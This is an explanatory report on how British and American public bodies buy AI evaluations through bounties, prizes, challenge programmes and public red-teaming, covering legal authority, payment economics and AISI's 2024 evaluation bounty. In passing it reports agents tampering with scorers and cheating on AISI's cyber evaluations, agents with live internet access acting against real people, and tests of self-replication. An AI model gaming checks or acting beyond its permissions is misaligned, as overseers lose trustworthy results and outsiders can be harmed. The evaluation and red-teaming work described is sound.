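# Prizes, bounties and crowdsourced red-teaming as ways for governments to acquire AI evaluations

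## What prizes, bounties and public red-teaming buy

Governments have begun to test AI systems themselves, but they often lack the tests, testers and findings they need. Public bodies usually acquire such things by contract, choosing a supplier, agreeing a specification and paying for delivery. Since 2023, some public bodies in Britain and the United States have instead offered bounties for new tests, backed public events at which volunteers try to make a chatbot misbehave, sponsored cash competitions to break AI agents, and invited developers to submit their systems for scoring.

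Four public offices matter most here, and three have changed their names. The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the initials. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, houses the US government's AI testing centre. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which supplies the US military with AI tools, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department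 of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Pentagon's change followed a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new wording marks no technical milestone.

### What an evaluation is

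An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, made up of tasks, instructions and a scoring rule. The simplest kind resembles a written exam. DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI, has 600 questions, and the roughly 30 models Scale tested averaged about 50% accuracy, with the best near 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

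Tests of whether a system can complete a task take more work to build. Suppose a government wants to know whether an AI agent can set up a server unaided. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Setting up a server is one of the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet, and AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a set of 50 tasks covering those skills. For the server task, the test's maker writes an instruction to rent a machine, install the software and put a given page online. The maker also builds a mock hosting company, so that the agent never touches a real one, and writes a scorer, which here is a short program that requests the page from outside and checks what comes back. The score is the share of runs, say out of fifty, in which the right page arrives.

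A buyer who receives a test that runs does not yet know whether it measures anything. The result depends on the agent scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and error handling around the model, and a poor scaffold can make a capable model appear incapable. The scoring can also be too easy to cheat. If the task is to get a server running, an agent with access to the scoring program might alter it so that the check passes without one. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Free-text answers are harder to score because no simple check will do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute has a language model grade such answers against a rubric written by experts, and calibrates those grades against human experts' scores.

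Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. In the server case, a red-teamer might try to talk an agent into renting a machine without permission, which its developer has trained it never to do. Sources differ on whether this counts as evaluation. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists red-teaming as one of several evaluation techniques, while NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, leaves it out of its guidance on running evaluations. For a buyer, the practical difference is that an automated evaluation can be rerun in the same form, whereas a red-teamer improvises, and AISI notes that its experts usually try each scenario only once.

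### Why a government wants its own

AI companies test their own models, and many public tests exist. One reason to want independent evaluations as well is that companies have an interest in how their results look. An outside evaluator can check their claims and choose which risks to examine. State evaluators can also use secret intelligence about who might misuse a system and how. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives a broader purpose, which is to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

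Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the questions. A government that holds its own unpublished test avoids this problem, at least for a while. AISI similarly keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

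Even a secret test becomes too easy as models improve. AISI found that language models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Once every model passes, the test no longer separates strong models from stronger ones, and somebody has to write a harder test. In February 2024 AISI had two dozen researchers and said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. A small office that keeps needing new tests has good reason to look for them outside.

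The money buys knowledge that a government may later act on, but it doesn't give the government control over the models. AISI is not a regulator, and it says that its tests are not "government safety certificates". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill.

### Tests, findings and measurements

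That knowledge comes in three forms, and a programme designed to produce one of them will mostly fail to produce the others.

A reusable test is a bundle of files, which for the server task would contain the instructions, the mock hosting company and the scorer. The government can run it on this year's models and next year's, and can keep its contents secret. The government can buy a test without anyone supplying a model, but the files have to work on its own machines, so a shared format helps. AISI released Inspect, its software for writing and running evaluations, as open source in April 2024, so people outside the institute can now write tests that it can run.

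Findings are confirmed failures of one particular model. In this case, the government would buy the record of a session in which a named agent rented the machine after its developer had trained it to refuse. A finding is concrete and the developer can act on it at once, but it becomes outdated when the developer patches the flaw or replaces the model. Findings also can't be used to calculate a failure rate unless someone has counted the attempts that found no failure. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, expects AI safety bounties to yield "a small number of novel insights" into existing systems. It also expects them to produce striking examples of danger, help discover talented people and serve as a backup to expert testing.

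Red-teamers need access to the model, and often permission too, since a developer's terms of service may forbid attacks on it. According to slides from NIST (2026), CAISI's agreements provided for access to models before release and a waiver of the terms of service, so that its staff could try to break the safeguards.

A government that already has a test can invite teams to submit systems and measure how they perform on it. Twenty teams might submit agents, and the agency would run each one on versions of the server task that no team has seen. NIST's AITE programme similarly scores models on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The agency learns how the systems compare, and it can also find faults in its test. If all twenty agents fail the same version, that version is probably broken.

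An agency without a test cannot score submissions. Collecting a thousand confirmed failures would not give it a test, though an engineer could build one from them with enough time.

### Who gets the money, and who bears the loss

A government has to decide whom it pays, when it pays, and who bears the loss if the work fails. Four arrangements differ on these points. The figures for the server test below are invented to show the mechanism.

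Under a contract, a chosen supplier must deliver specified work for payment, either in stages or on delivery. The agency describes the server test it wants, compares bids, and picks a firm that will do the job in 60 hours for £9,000. If the scorer then turns out to be easy to fool, the firm repairs it at its own expense under a fixed price, but the agency pays for the repair if the firm charges by the hour. Either way, the agency's timetable depends on one supplier, and the agency loses months if that supplier can't write a sound test.

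A bounty is an open offer to pay a stated sum for each accepted result. Suppose the agency publishes its criteria and offers £9,000 for every server test that meets them. Ten teams build one and three pass. The agency pays £27,000 for three tests it has already seen work, and the other seven teams get nothing for 420 hours of labour. The agency loses the time its staff spent reviewing the seven failures. Two of the three passing tests may also be near copies of each other, and the agency owes the money for both unless its rules say otherwise.

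Under a bounty, entrants bear the risk that their work will be rejected. If building the test costs an entrant *c* and the chance of acceptance is *p*, a bounty *B* is worth pursuing for money alone only when *pB* is at least *c*. With a 30% chance of acceptance, a £9,000 bounty for 60 hours' work is worth £2,700 in expectation, or £45 an hour, compared with the contractor's £150. Somebody who values those hours at £9,000 would need a bounty of £30,000. A bounty set at the contract price will therefore attract people who value their time less, who rate their chances higher (rightly or not), or who want something besides the money, such as a reputation or a job. A sponsor can narrow the gap by screening early and sharing costs, as AISI did when it offered £2,000 for computing to applicants whose designs passed a first review.

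Companies also pay bounties for findings. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a safety flaw in its agent products, as Quinn reported, and up to $100,000 for a conventional security flaw.

A prize competition pays only the entrants whose results meet announced criteria or rank highest. Ranking distinguishes many prizes from bounties. If the agency offers £20,000 for the best server test it receives by 1 March, it knows its maximum bill in advance, but the maker of a sound second-best test receives nothing. The agency pays after judging, and the losers bear their own costs. A contest can also combine the two approaches by paying for every accepted flaw and adding a sum for whoever finds the most.

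NIST uses the term "challenge programme" for an organised evaluation to which outside teams submit systems or data, often without a cash prize. The teams pay for their own preparation and receive a score, and the agency pays for the test data and the scoring. The agency loses nothing when a system does badly, because it wanted to find out how well the system would do. It does lose out if too few teams take part, or if the test data prove faulty after everyone has submitted.

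Public red-teaming is an activity rather than a way of paying for one, so it does not belong on a list with prizes and bounties. Experts can do it under contract, participants in a bounty programme can do it for a reward per confirmed failure, and volunteers at a conference can do it out of interest. Even when the volunteers are unpaid, someone has to pay for access to the models, a room and people to check the results.

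A US agency can also obtain a test through a cooperative research and development agreement, under which it does research with an outside partner and may contribute staff and facilities but can't give the partner money. DualChem came out of such an agreement. Scale and the institute announced the partnership in February 2025, and its first test appeared in October 2026. Grants are another option, but a grant supports a line of research without guaranteeing the funder a working test.

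### The programmes

The main programmes began between 2023 and 2026. In August 2023 the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas held a public red-teaming event for generative AI, with White House support, and a second followed in August 2024. The CDAO opened the first of its AI bias bounties in January 2024. NIST started two challenge programmes that spring, GenAI and ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), and added AITE in 2026. AISI launched its bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds on 5 November 2024. In the spring of 2025 it sponsored a competition, hosted on the security company Gray Swan's platform, to break AI agents. Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April that the US institute had joined as co-judge.

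## Finding the legal authority and choosing who runs the programme

To launch one of these programmes, an agency needs legal authority to pay people it has not hired, rules that those people have accepted, and permission for them to test a model that usually belongs to a company. In the United States, statutes grant the authority to pay and set many of the rules. Permission to test has to be obtained separately, because an agency cannot waive rights that belong to someone else.

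### The two American prize statutes

Federal agencies can sometimes run a contest under their ordinary powers to make grants and contracts, according to the General Services Administration's guide *Prize competitions*. Two statutes explicitly let agencies pay prizes. The U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section (15 U.S.C. 3719), which Congress enacted in January 2011, covers every federal agency outside the legislative branch. Its *Prizes for advanced technology achievements* section (10 U.S.C. 4025) dates from 1999 and covers only the Pentagon.

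| | Civilian statute (15 U.S.C. 3719) | Pentagon statute (10 U.S.C. 4025) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To stimulate innovation that could advance the agency's mission | To recognise outstanding research, technology or prototypes with military potential, or management practices that help bring technology into use |
| Public notice | Wide advertising, plus a notice on a government website giving the subject, eligibility rules, registration process, prize amount and basis for choosing winners | A widely advertised call for submissions |
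| Foreigners | Cash only for US citizens, permanent residents, and firms incorporated and mainly based in the US | No rule |
| Liability and insurance | Entrants waive claims against the government and carry insurance, unless the agency waives the insurance | No rule |
| Judges | No financial, employment or family ties to entrants | No rule |
| Rights in entrants' work | The government gains none without written consent, but may negotiate a licence | No rule |
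| Approval | Agency head, above $1 million in awards; 30 days' notice to Congress, above $50 million | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, above $2 million in cash or for any prize worth over $20 million |
| Private money | Allowed, with no special consideration for donors | Allowed on the same condition, and donors may give goods |
| Outside administrators | Allowed, by grant, contract or other agreement | No rule |

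Neither statute mentions tests of AI systems, so an official has to justify the programme under their general wording. A prize for a working server test is easy to justify under the civilian statute, which expressly allows "point solution" prizes for a well-defined problem. That statute also allows prizes that encourage contestants to develop new skills, which might cover a public red-teaming event, and any other type that the agency head thinks will stimulate innovation. The Pentagon's wording is narrower. A new test plausibly counts as technology development, but a transcript of a chatbot misbehaving looks less like an "outstanding achievement" in research. A careful lawyer might therefore want a different authority for a bounty on findings.

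Only certain officials can use the Pentagon's statute: the under secretaries for research and for acquisition, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit (which brings commercial technology into the military), and the acquisition chief of each military department. The head of the CDAO is not among them, so that office would need one of these officials to act for it, or another legal basis. Unlike the civilian statute, the Pentagon's allows the prize itself to be a procurement contract and treats the contest as a competitive procedure under procurement law. A Pentagon office could therefore reward the maker of the best server test with a contract to maintain it, apparently without holding a second competition.

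Congress amended the Pentagon's statute in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Editorial Notes* record that the amendment added the Defense Innovation Unit's director and doubled the approval thresholds, which had been $1 million for cash and $10 million for any prize. The civilian statute last changed in 2022, when Congress amended only a cross-reference. A later release of the Code, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3719*, has the same $1 million and $50 million thresholds. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed a biotechnology prize programme under the Pentagon's statute and a prize pilot for the Defense Innovation Unit, neither specific to AI.

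### The clauses in use

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the civilian statute for its AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA's director originally held the Pentagon's own prize power, but Congress moved that power to other officials in 2006. Between 2023 and 2025, teams in the challenge built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the challenge's design and results, describes it as the largest contest of its kind to date. Under DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), anyone who submitted an entry accepted a binding legal agreement.

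The prize pool was $29.5 million. Up to seven small businesses would each receive $1 million for a written proposal, up to seven semifinal winners would get $2 million each, and the top three finalists would share $8.5 million. A prize pool of that size needs the agency head's approval but not advance notice to Congress.

The U.S. Code also forbids an agency to announce a prize until it has all the money, either as an appropriation or as a written commitment from a private donor or a state or local government. That rule suits a ranked prize better than a bounty. An offer of $9,000 for every acceptable server test sets no limit on the total, so an agency relying on the statute would have to announce one and stop paying when it got there. DARPA also guarded against paying for weak entries by requiring a team to outperform the best publicly available tools to win a semifinal or final prize.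 Under its rules, DARPA did not have to pay if it had no appropriated funds available, so winners still faced some risk of not being paid.

The nationality rule limits who can win cash, but the agency can still let others take part. DARPA admitted people of every nationality, as long as each team included at least one US citizen or permanent resident. It dealt with one official representative per team, who had to meet the same condition, and took no responsibility for dividing the money among the other members. GSA's *Federal AI Hackathon* had the same limit on cash prizes. This is a disadvantage for an agency that wants skilled attackers from anywhere, because a foreign tester working alone abroad can submit a finding but cannot collect the reward.

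Entrants also carry most of the legal risk. They must waive claims against the government and its "related entities" (including contractors, suppliers and cooperating parties) for any loss that does not involve wilful misconduct. They must also have insurance, or show that they could pay, for third-party claims and damage to government property. If a contestant's agent got out of the mock hosting company and damaged a real one, and the real company sued the government, the contestant would have to cover the claim. Few hobbyists have such insurance, so the agency's power to waive the requirement matters a good deal for public red-teaming. However, the agency cannot make entrants waive claims over its own unauthorised use or disclosure of their trade secrets.

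Another clause makes entrants responsible for complying with export-control and non-proliferation law. Someone who writes test questions about dangerous chemistry therefore has to work out alone whether sending them abroad is legal.

Paying a prize for a test does not give an agency the right to use it. A government that wants to rerun the server test every year and keep it secret needs a licence from the maker and a promise not to publish, and it should put both in the rules before anyone enters. DARPA wanted wide release instead, so it required teams that accepted a semifinal prize to release their semifinal and final systems as open source within two weeks of the final. If they failed to, DARPA could release the code itself. The requirement exempted commercial products and anything a team had owned before the contest, and it did not apply to the small-business prizes.

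The statute bars people with ties to an entrant from judging, but not people with ties to the company whose model is being tested. An employee of that company has a reason to reject damaging findings, yet could serve as a judge as long as neither the company nor anyone close to the employee had entered. An agency has to close this gap in its own rules. DARPA showed its judges the list of contestants, required them to disclose any conflicts of interest or certify that they had none, and made them sign non-disclosure agreements. It also barred companies from entering if they had signed collaboration agreements with it. Axios reported that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave entrants more than $1 million in credits for their models.

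The public notice is simple to arrange. Agencies usually posted it on Challenge.gov, which the statute gives as an example of a suitable website, but that site closed on 30 March 2026, according to the grants aggregator Granted AI. Agencies now submit their contests for listing on USA.gov, as *Information for federal challenge managers* explains.

Rules can change after they are published. DARPA reserved the right to revise its terms at any time, and it issued five versions of the rulebook in under eight months. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also set up an arbitration process for unforeseen problems during a round. DARPA's leadership could put a problem and a list of remedies to the finalists, who had 24 hours to review them before their team leaders voted. The programme manager would break a tie.

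An agency should also keep a record of why it chose a prize. Every two years the White House science office must report to Congress on competitions under the civilian statute and explain why each prize was preferable to a contract, grant or cooperative agreement.

### Section 1542 and AI bug bounties

Congress has legislated once specifically on bounties for flaws in the Pentagon's AI models. Section 1542 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 required the CDAO to develop a bug bounty programme within 180 days, if funds allowed (AGORA, *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")*, 2023). The programme was to cover the "foundational" models (broadly trained generative ones) that the Pentagon was integrating into its operations.

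The section required the CDAO to develop the programme and brief Congress within a year, but lets it choose whether to run the programme. The section does not set rewards or cite a prize authority, though permission to carry out a bug bounty presumably includes permission to pay rewards.

The law's most useful provision requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure, "as may be appropriate", that Pentagon contracts allow for participation in the bounty programme. A supplier that signs such a contract agrees in advance to let outsiders look for flaws in its model. The words "as may be appropriate" give the Pentagon room to leave this term out of a contract, for instance when a supplier objects. A 2023 bill in the U.S. Congress contained the same provision without those words.

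Section 1543 of the same act required a prize competition, under the Pentagon's statute, to evaluate tools that detect or watermark AI-generated content. Federal agencies could take part, whereas the civilian statute bars them from winning cash. The authority for the competition expired on 31 December 2025.

### Paying a bounty in Britain

British ministers can offer prizes without a specific statute, because the Crown's common-law powers let them make contracts and payments as long as Parliament has voted the money and no statute prevents it. Section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 also lets the government support scientific research, which seems broad enough to include new AI tests. Either power could cover AISI's bounty, though this is an inference from the general law and not AISI's own account of its authority.

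The published terms of a British bounty have to cover more, because no prize statute sets rules on nationality, insurance, judges' conflicts of interest or ownership of the tests. An official can pay a tester in Lagos if the terms allow it, but can also forget to ask for a licence to use the tests.

### Who runs the programme

A government can run the programme itself, as NIST does with GenAI. It then controls the test data, the criteria and the results, which matters most when the findings are sensitive or the test has to stay secret. But its staff have to register entrants, answer their questions, check submissions and pay out any prize money, and a small testing office may have nobody to spare.

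The CDAO instead hired outside help for its AI bias bounties. A bounty platform already has registered testers, a system for receiving their reports and a way to pay them. The civilian statute lets an agency hand the administration of a contest to a company, a non-profit or a state or local government, and GSA keeps a list of vendors that can advertise a contest, run it and help with the judging. The statute's rules still apply when a vendor runs the contest, so a platform cannot pay prize money to a foreigner whom the agency could not have paid. The agency also has to specify in its contract who receives the raw submissions, or it may get a summary of the findings without the data to check it.

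Co-sponsoring a private contest, as AISI did on Gray Swan's platform in 2025, is quicker still, because the host may already have the rules, the entrants and the AI companies' cooperation. The public body adds money, expertise or judges, and its influence depends on what it negotiates before the launch. In the United States, if the contest belongs to the agency, the statute's limits appear to cover donated prize money too, but if it belongs to the host, the agency needs another power to contribute funds, such as authority to award grants or contracts. An agency that supplies only a judge, as the US institute did in the same contest, needs no power to pay prizes.

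A government can also endorse an event, as the White House did with the 2023 red-teaming at DEF CON. An endorsement costs almost nothing and can bring in companies and volunteers who would otherwise stay away. But it gives the government no right to the data and no say over what the organisers count as a success, and the public may still hold the government responsible if something goes wrong. DARPA was wary of appearing to endorse companies, so the AI Cyber Challenge website named its corporate collaborators beside a notice that their appearance there was not a government endorsement.

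### Permission to test the model

None of these arrangements authorises anybody to attack a company's model. A tester who breaks the developer's terms of service can lose their account and might face legal action. Commercial chatbots run on computers that the developer owns or rents, and both the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 penalise access to a computer without authorisation. Under the British act, authorisation depends on whether somebody entitled to control the access consented. Typing an adversarial prompt into a public chatbot probably breaks neither law, but the legal risk may still deter volunteers.

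The agency cannot remove this risk by itself. If a developer sued an entrant, the waiver in the civilian statute would probably leave the entrant with no recourse against the agency that had invited the attack.

The developer's written consent solves most of the problem. The waivers in CAISI's agreements covered its own staff. A public contest needs a waiver that covers every registered entrant and specifies the models, the permitted methods, the dates and what entrants may publish. A developer can consent only for itself, however. If it lets testers persuade its agent to rent a machine, its consent does not extend to the hosting company, which is another reason to build a mock one.

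A legal safe harbour protects anyone who follows stated rules, without a separate permission for each tester. A developer can publish one by promising not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts, but that promise does not bind prosecutors. A statutory safe harbour could protect testers even from a developer that had refused consent. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy does not stop private lawsuits, and the department can withdraw it. It also concerns security flaws, so a tester looking for racial bias or for advice on chemical weapons cannot be sure of its protection.

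An official who copies rules from another contest can accidentally undo the consent. DARPA required finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge to obey the AI companies' terms of service, and warned that misuse could lead to disqualification. This made sense because the teams used the companies' models as tools. In a red-teaming contest, the same clause could forbid the testing the sponsor is paying for.

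Consent matters less when a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Testers can then run a copy on their own machines, though the licence may still restrict what they do with it. The developer of a closed model can decline to take part, or offer last year's model and keep back the new one. A government that runs a public contest therefore learns only about the closed models that companies were willing to expose, which may well be the ones they were least worried about.

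## Buying new tests through the UK bounty

A government that buys tests can put off most of these negotiations until it wants to run the tests. AISI did this on 5 November 2024, when it opened its bounty and asked individuals and organisations for evaluations of autonomous agents and for agent scaffolds.

The evaluations had to test whether an agent can carry out dangerous tasks without help, or has the basic skills those tasks require. AISI gave the example of a system copying itself across the internet, so the server test described earlier would have fitted the call. The call left out chemistry and biology, which AISI also tests models on. AISI argued that having more tests would make it less likely to overlook a risk, and that more finely graded tests would help it determine the level of ability at which a government should worry.

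AISI offered to buy or license scaffolds that made models better at planning, execution and coding, so that it would not underestimate what models could do. Applicants had to deliver them as Inspect "solvers", the components of an Inspect test that attempt the task. AISI also listed existing scaffolds that it wanted in Inspect, so applicants could earn money by converting one of those.

### From a design to a payment

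Applicants first sent in a test design or a scaffold proposal, and a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed each one. AISI moved the deadline from 30 November to 14 December, citing higher-than-expected interest, and promised feedback between 15 December and 19 January 2025.

Applicants whose test designs passed received £2,000 for computing and agreed a timetable with AISI. They then built their tests with feedback from AISI. AISI hoped to have most of the work by 15 February and set 15 March 2025 as the final date. An applicant who heard on 19 January therefore had just under eight weeks. A 50-hour job would then take six or seven hours a week, which a person with a full-time job could manage.

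AISI held two online question sessions in the first week and offered to match applicants who had similar ideas, but some people still missed this help. *Getting started with model evaluations*, a blog post by a would-be applicant, describes finding the bounty two days before the deadline with little experience of Inspect. The blogger got the software running and worked through its examples before noticing that the first stage required only a design. The blogger still could not tell how big a test had to be, or whether a few prompts that broke a model would be enough. This is one person's experience, but a sample design at the start of the call would have answered both questions.

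AISI paid the bounty itself only for a finished test that met its criteria. It expected to pay £100–200 per development hour, or £3,000–15,000 for a typical successful task, and more for exceptional work. Those rates imply 15–30 hours of work for £3,000 and 75–150 hours for £15,000.

The call based payment on the development time "required" and on how well the test met the criteria. Paying for hours spent would reward slow work. If one developer built the server test in 30 hours and another took 60 to build its equal, the slower one would earn twice as much. The word "required" let AISI use its own estimate of how long the job should take, as a buyer does when pricing a contract.

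### How the design stage lowers the price

Suppose a test takes 50 hours to build, the developer values their time at £100 an hour, and one finished test in five earns a payment. The work costs £5,000, so the developer would need a £25,000 prize (£5,000 divided by 0.2) to break even, but AISI usually paid at most £15,000.

Now suppose the first five of those hours go into a design, 25% of designs pass, and AISI accepts 80% of the resulting tests. The overall chance of payment is still 20%, but most entrants stop after five hours. These pass rates are hypothetical because AISI published none.

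| | Build the whole test, then submit it | Submit a design, then build |
|---|---|---|
| Work done before any decision | 50 hours (£5,000) | 5 hours (£500) |
| Chance that the design passes | No design stage | 25% |
| Chance that a finished test passes | 20% | 80% |
| Overall chance of payment | 20% | 20% |
| Expected cost to each entrant | £5,000 | £500 + (25% × £4,500) = £1,625 |
| Payment needed to break even | £25,000 | £8,125 |

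In general, if the design costs *d*, the build costs *b*, a design passes with probability *q* and a finished test passes with probability *r*, the break-even payment is

*B* = (*d* + *qb*) / *qr* = *d*/*qr* + *b*/*r*.

Here the design accounts for £2,500 of the total (£500 divided by 0.2) and the build for £5,625 (£4,500 divided by 0.8). The saving comes from the build, because nobody spends the 45 hours it takes until the chance of success reaches 80%.

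At AISI's rates, a 50-hour test would have earned £5,000–10,000. This developer needed £8,125, or £162.50 an hour, to break even, so the offer made sense for them only if AISI paid well above its minimum. Once an applicant has passed the design stage, the £500 spent on it is gone either way, and a payment of £5,625 is enough to justify carrying on. AISI also promised to tell these applicants as early as it could how likely they were to win the payout, so that somebody with a weak test could stop before spending more time on it.

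These figures exclude computing costs. Agent tests can be expensive to develop because each trial run may involve hundreds of calls to a commercial model. If the applicant had to pay for £2,000 of computing in the build stage, the break-even payment would rise to £10,625, above the top of AISI's range for the job. The award keeps it at £8,125. In a contest without a design stage or an award, the same developer would need a payment of £35,000 to break even.

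The design stage benefits the sponsor too. Without it, 100 entrants do 5,000 hours of work, and the sponsor reviews 100 finished tests to find 20 good ones. With it, the entrants do 1,625 hours of work, and the sponsor reviews 100 short designs and 25 finished tests. The sponsor spends £50,000 on computing awards, or £2,500 for each test it accepts. It can also limit its total bill by passing only as many designs as it can afford, and reject a near copy of another test before anybody builds it.

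All of this depends on whether reviewers can recognise a good test from its design. If AISI had passed a quarter of the designs at random, finished tests would still have had a 20% chance of acceptance, and the overall chance of payment would have dropped to 5%. The break-even payment would then be £32,500, more than with no design stage. Reviewers can probably spot a design that tests the wrong skill or resembles an existing test. They are less likely to spot a scorer that an agent can fool, because nobody has written the scorer yet.

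### What a finished test had to contain

The call referred applicants to the technical standard for AISI's collection of autonomy tests, *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* by Black, Arbeid and colleagues. The standard separates requirements for submissions from recommendations.

Every test had to be in Inspect format and follow a template, with standard folders and documentation and code that passed automatic checks. AISI took over maintenance of each test it accepted, so it also required a file explaining how to maintain and extend the test. In June 2026 AISI was still using Inspect for many of its evaluations of the most advanced models.

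Scoring had to be fully automatic. The server test easily meets this requirement, but a test of whether an agent can write a persuasive letter would not, unless its maker found a way to score the letter without human readers. Black and colleagues discouraged asking a language model to give each answer a mark, because such marks are known to be inaccurate and biased. They recommended using a model only to check whether an answer matched a known correct one. They recommended pass or fail as the main result, with more detailed scores alongside it.

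Makers also had to prove that the test could be solved, using an Inspect log that showed a human or a leading model completing at least one sample, or one in each category if the test had several. Without such proof, a score of zero might mean only that a file was missing. However, if the server test had fifty versions in a single category, 49 could be broken and the submission would still meet the rule. Makers also had to run the test on a leading model and check the logs for connection errors, faulty tools and anything else that could make the model look weaker than it was.

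Any custom tool or scorer needed unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right result for a known input. For the server scorer, they might supply the correct page, then the wrong page, then no page, and check that only the first passes. Unit tests catch coding mistakes, but the standard did not require anyone to try to cheat the scorer. AISI later found cheating in its own evaluations, so a similar standard written today should probably require this.

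A safety rule barred makers from encouraging an agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world, and required them to simulate the dangerous parts instead. AISI has since described, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), a cyber evaluation in which it gave agents internet access and some of them acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened its rules on internet access and test design. It has not linked the incident to a bounty test, but an outsider's test that needs the live internet would carry the same danger.

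The standard recommended asking an expert how they would do the task. A programmer who has never run a hosting business might think setting up a server takes an afternoon, when a professional has a script that does it in five minutes. If that programmer wrote the test, they would overestimate what an agent had achieved by passing it. The standard also advised makers to measure one ability at a time, to replace live websites with fixed copies, and to split a long task into parts so that a failed run still gave some information.

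### Keeping the test out of training data

The standard required makers to keep each test secret by working in a private copy of AISI's template repository (an online folder that tracks changes to code) and inviting an AISI reviewer into it. After approval, AISI moved the test to its own private repository.

Makers also had to put a canary string in the test's documentation. A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that nobody would type by chance. An AI company that finds it in its training data knows that a test has leaked and can remove the file. AISI could also check for leaks without access to the training data, by giving a model the start of the string and seeing whether it produces the rest.

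The method has some weaknesses. Every entrant used the same string, so a match would show that some test had leaked but not which one. Black and colleagues also printed the string in the standard, which is a public web page, so a model that can recite the string may have learned it there without seeing any test. A company can check where the string came from by searching its own data and reading the surrounding text, but AISI cannot do that from outside. And if somebody describes a test on a forum in their own words, the description won't contain the string.

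### How long a test stays hard

Black and colleagues recommended that tests be hard enough that models would not master them within 12–24 months, but they did not require this, so a test could meet every requirement and still be too easy to be worth much.

The target was harder to meet than it looked. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated eight months. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one. At the faster rate, a maker who wanted a test to last two years would have had to design it for a model that could do a week's work when the best current model could do about an hour's. Two later models beat both trends. These figures cover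 hacking, not autonomy in general, but they suggest that few people could have judged the right difficulty in the winter of 2024–25.

Results on self-replication, the call's own example, are a little more encouraging. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success on its tests of that skill rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. After two years, the tests could still distinguish strong models from weaker ones, though perhaps not for much longer. Other tests have been obsolete from the start. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2 December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that AISI had built.

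The standard addressed this problem best through its preference for tests with adjustable difficulty. The maker of the server test could let AISI switch on a firewall, remove the instructions or require the agent to earn the rent first. A buyer might reasonably pay more for such a test than for three fixed ones, because the buyer can make it harder without running another bounty.

### Rights and results

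AISI set out its intellectual property terms in separate documents, one for tests and one for scaffolds, and didn't summarise them in the call itself. Some of the terms can be inferred from how AISI handled accepted tests. It copied each one into its own repository and maintained it there, so it needed permission to copy and modify the work. It also needed the maker to promise not to publish the test, but the standard required secrecy only indirectly, through the private repository.

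AISI does not appear to have published how many people applied, how many received the £2,000, how many tests it paid for, or whether it has used any of them on a model. The extended deadline suggests there was demand, but without these figures nobody outside AISI can work out what a usable test cost. AISI did report over a hundred applications in three months for a later grant scheme, the AISI Challenge Fund.

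The institute later bought similar work by contract. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a notice from its parent department, DSIT, records a £5 million contract concluded on 1 July 2025, after 18 tenders. That sum would have paid for more than 300 tests at the top of the bounty's usual range. The contract shows that AISI had not come to rely on bounties alone. It doesn't prove that the bounty failed, because it covered research as well as tests, and an office can sensibly use both bounties and contracts.

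### METR's bounty for tasks

AISI thanked METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, for guidance on the bounty. METR had been buying tests from the public for some time. It offered $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task, and more for especially valuable tasks, according to the *Introduction* to its guide for task developers. METR had paid out over $100,000 by the time it closed its bounty to new submissions on 18 November 2024, thirteen days after AISI's bounty opened. It later described the pause as indefinite.

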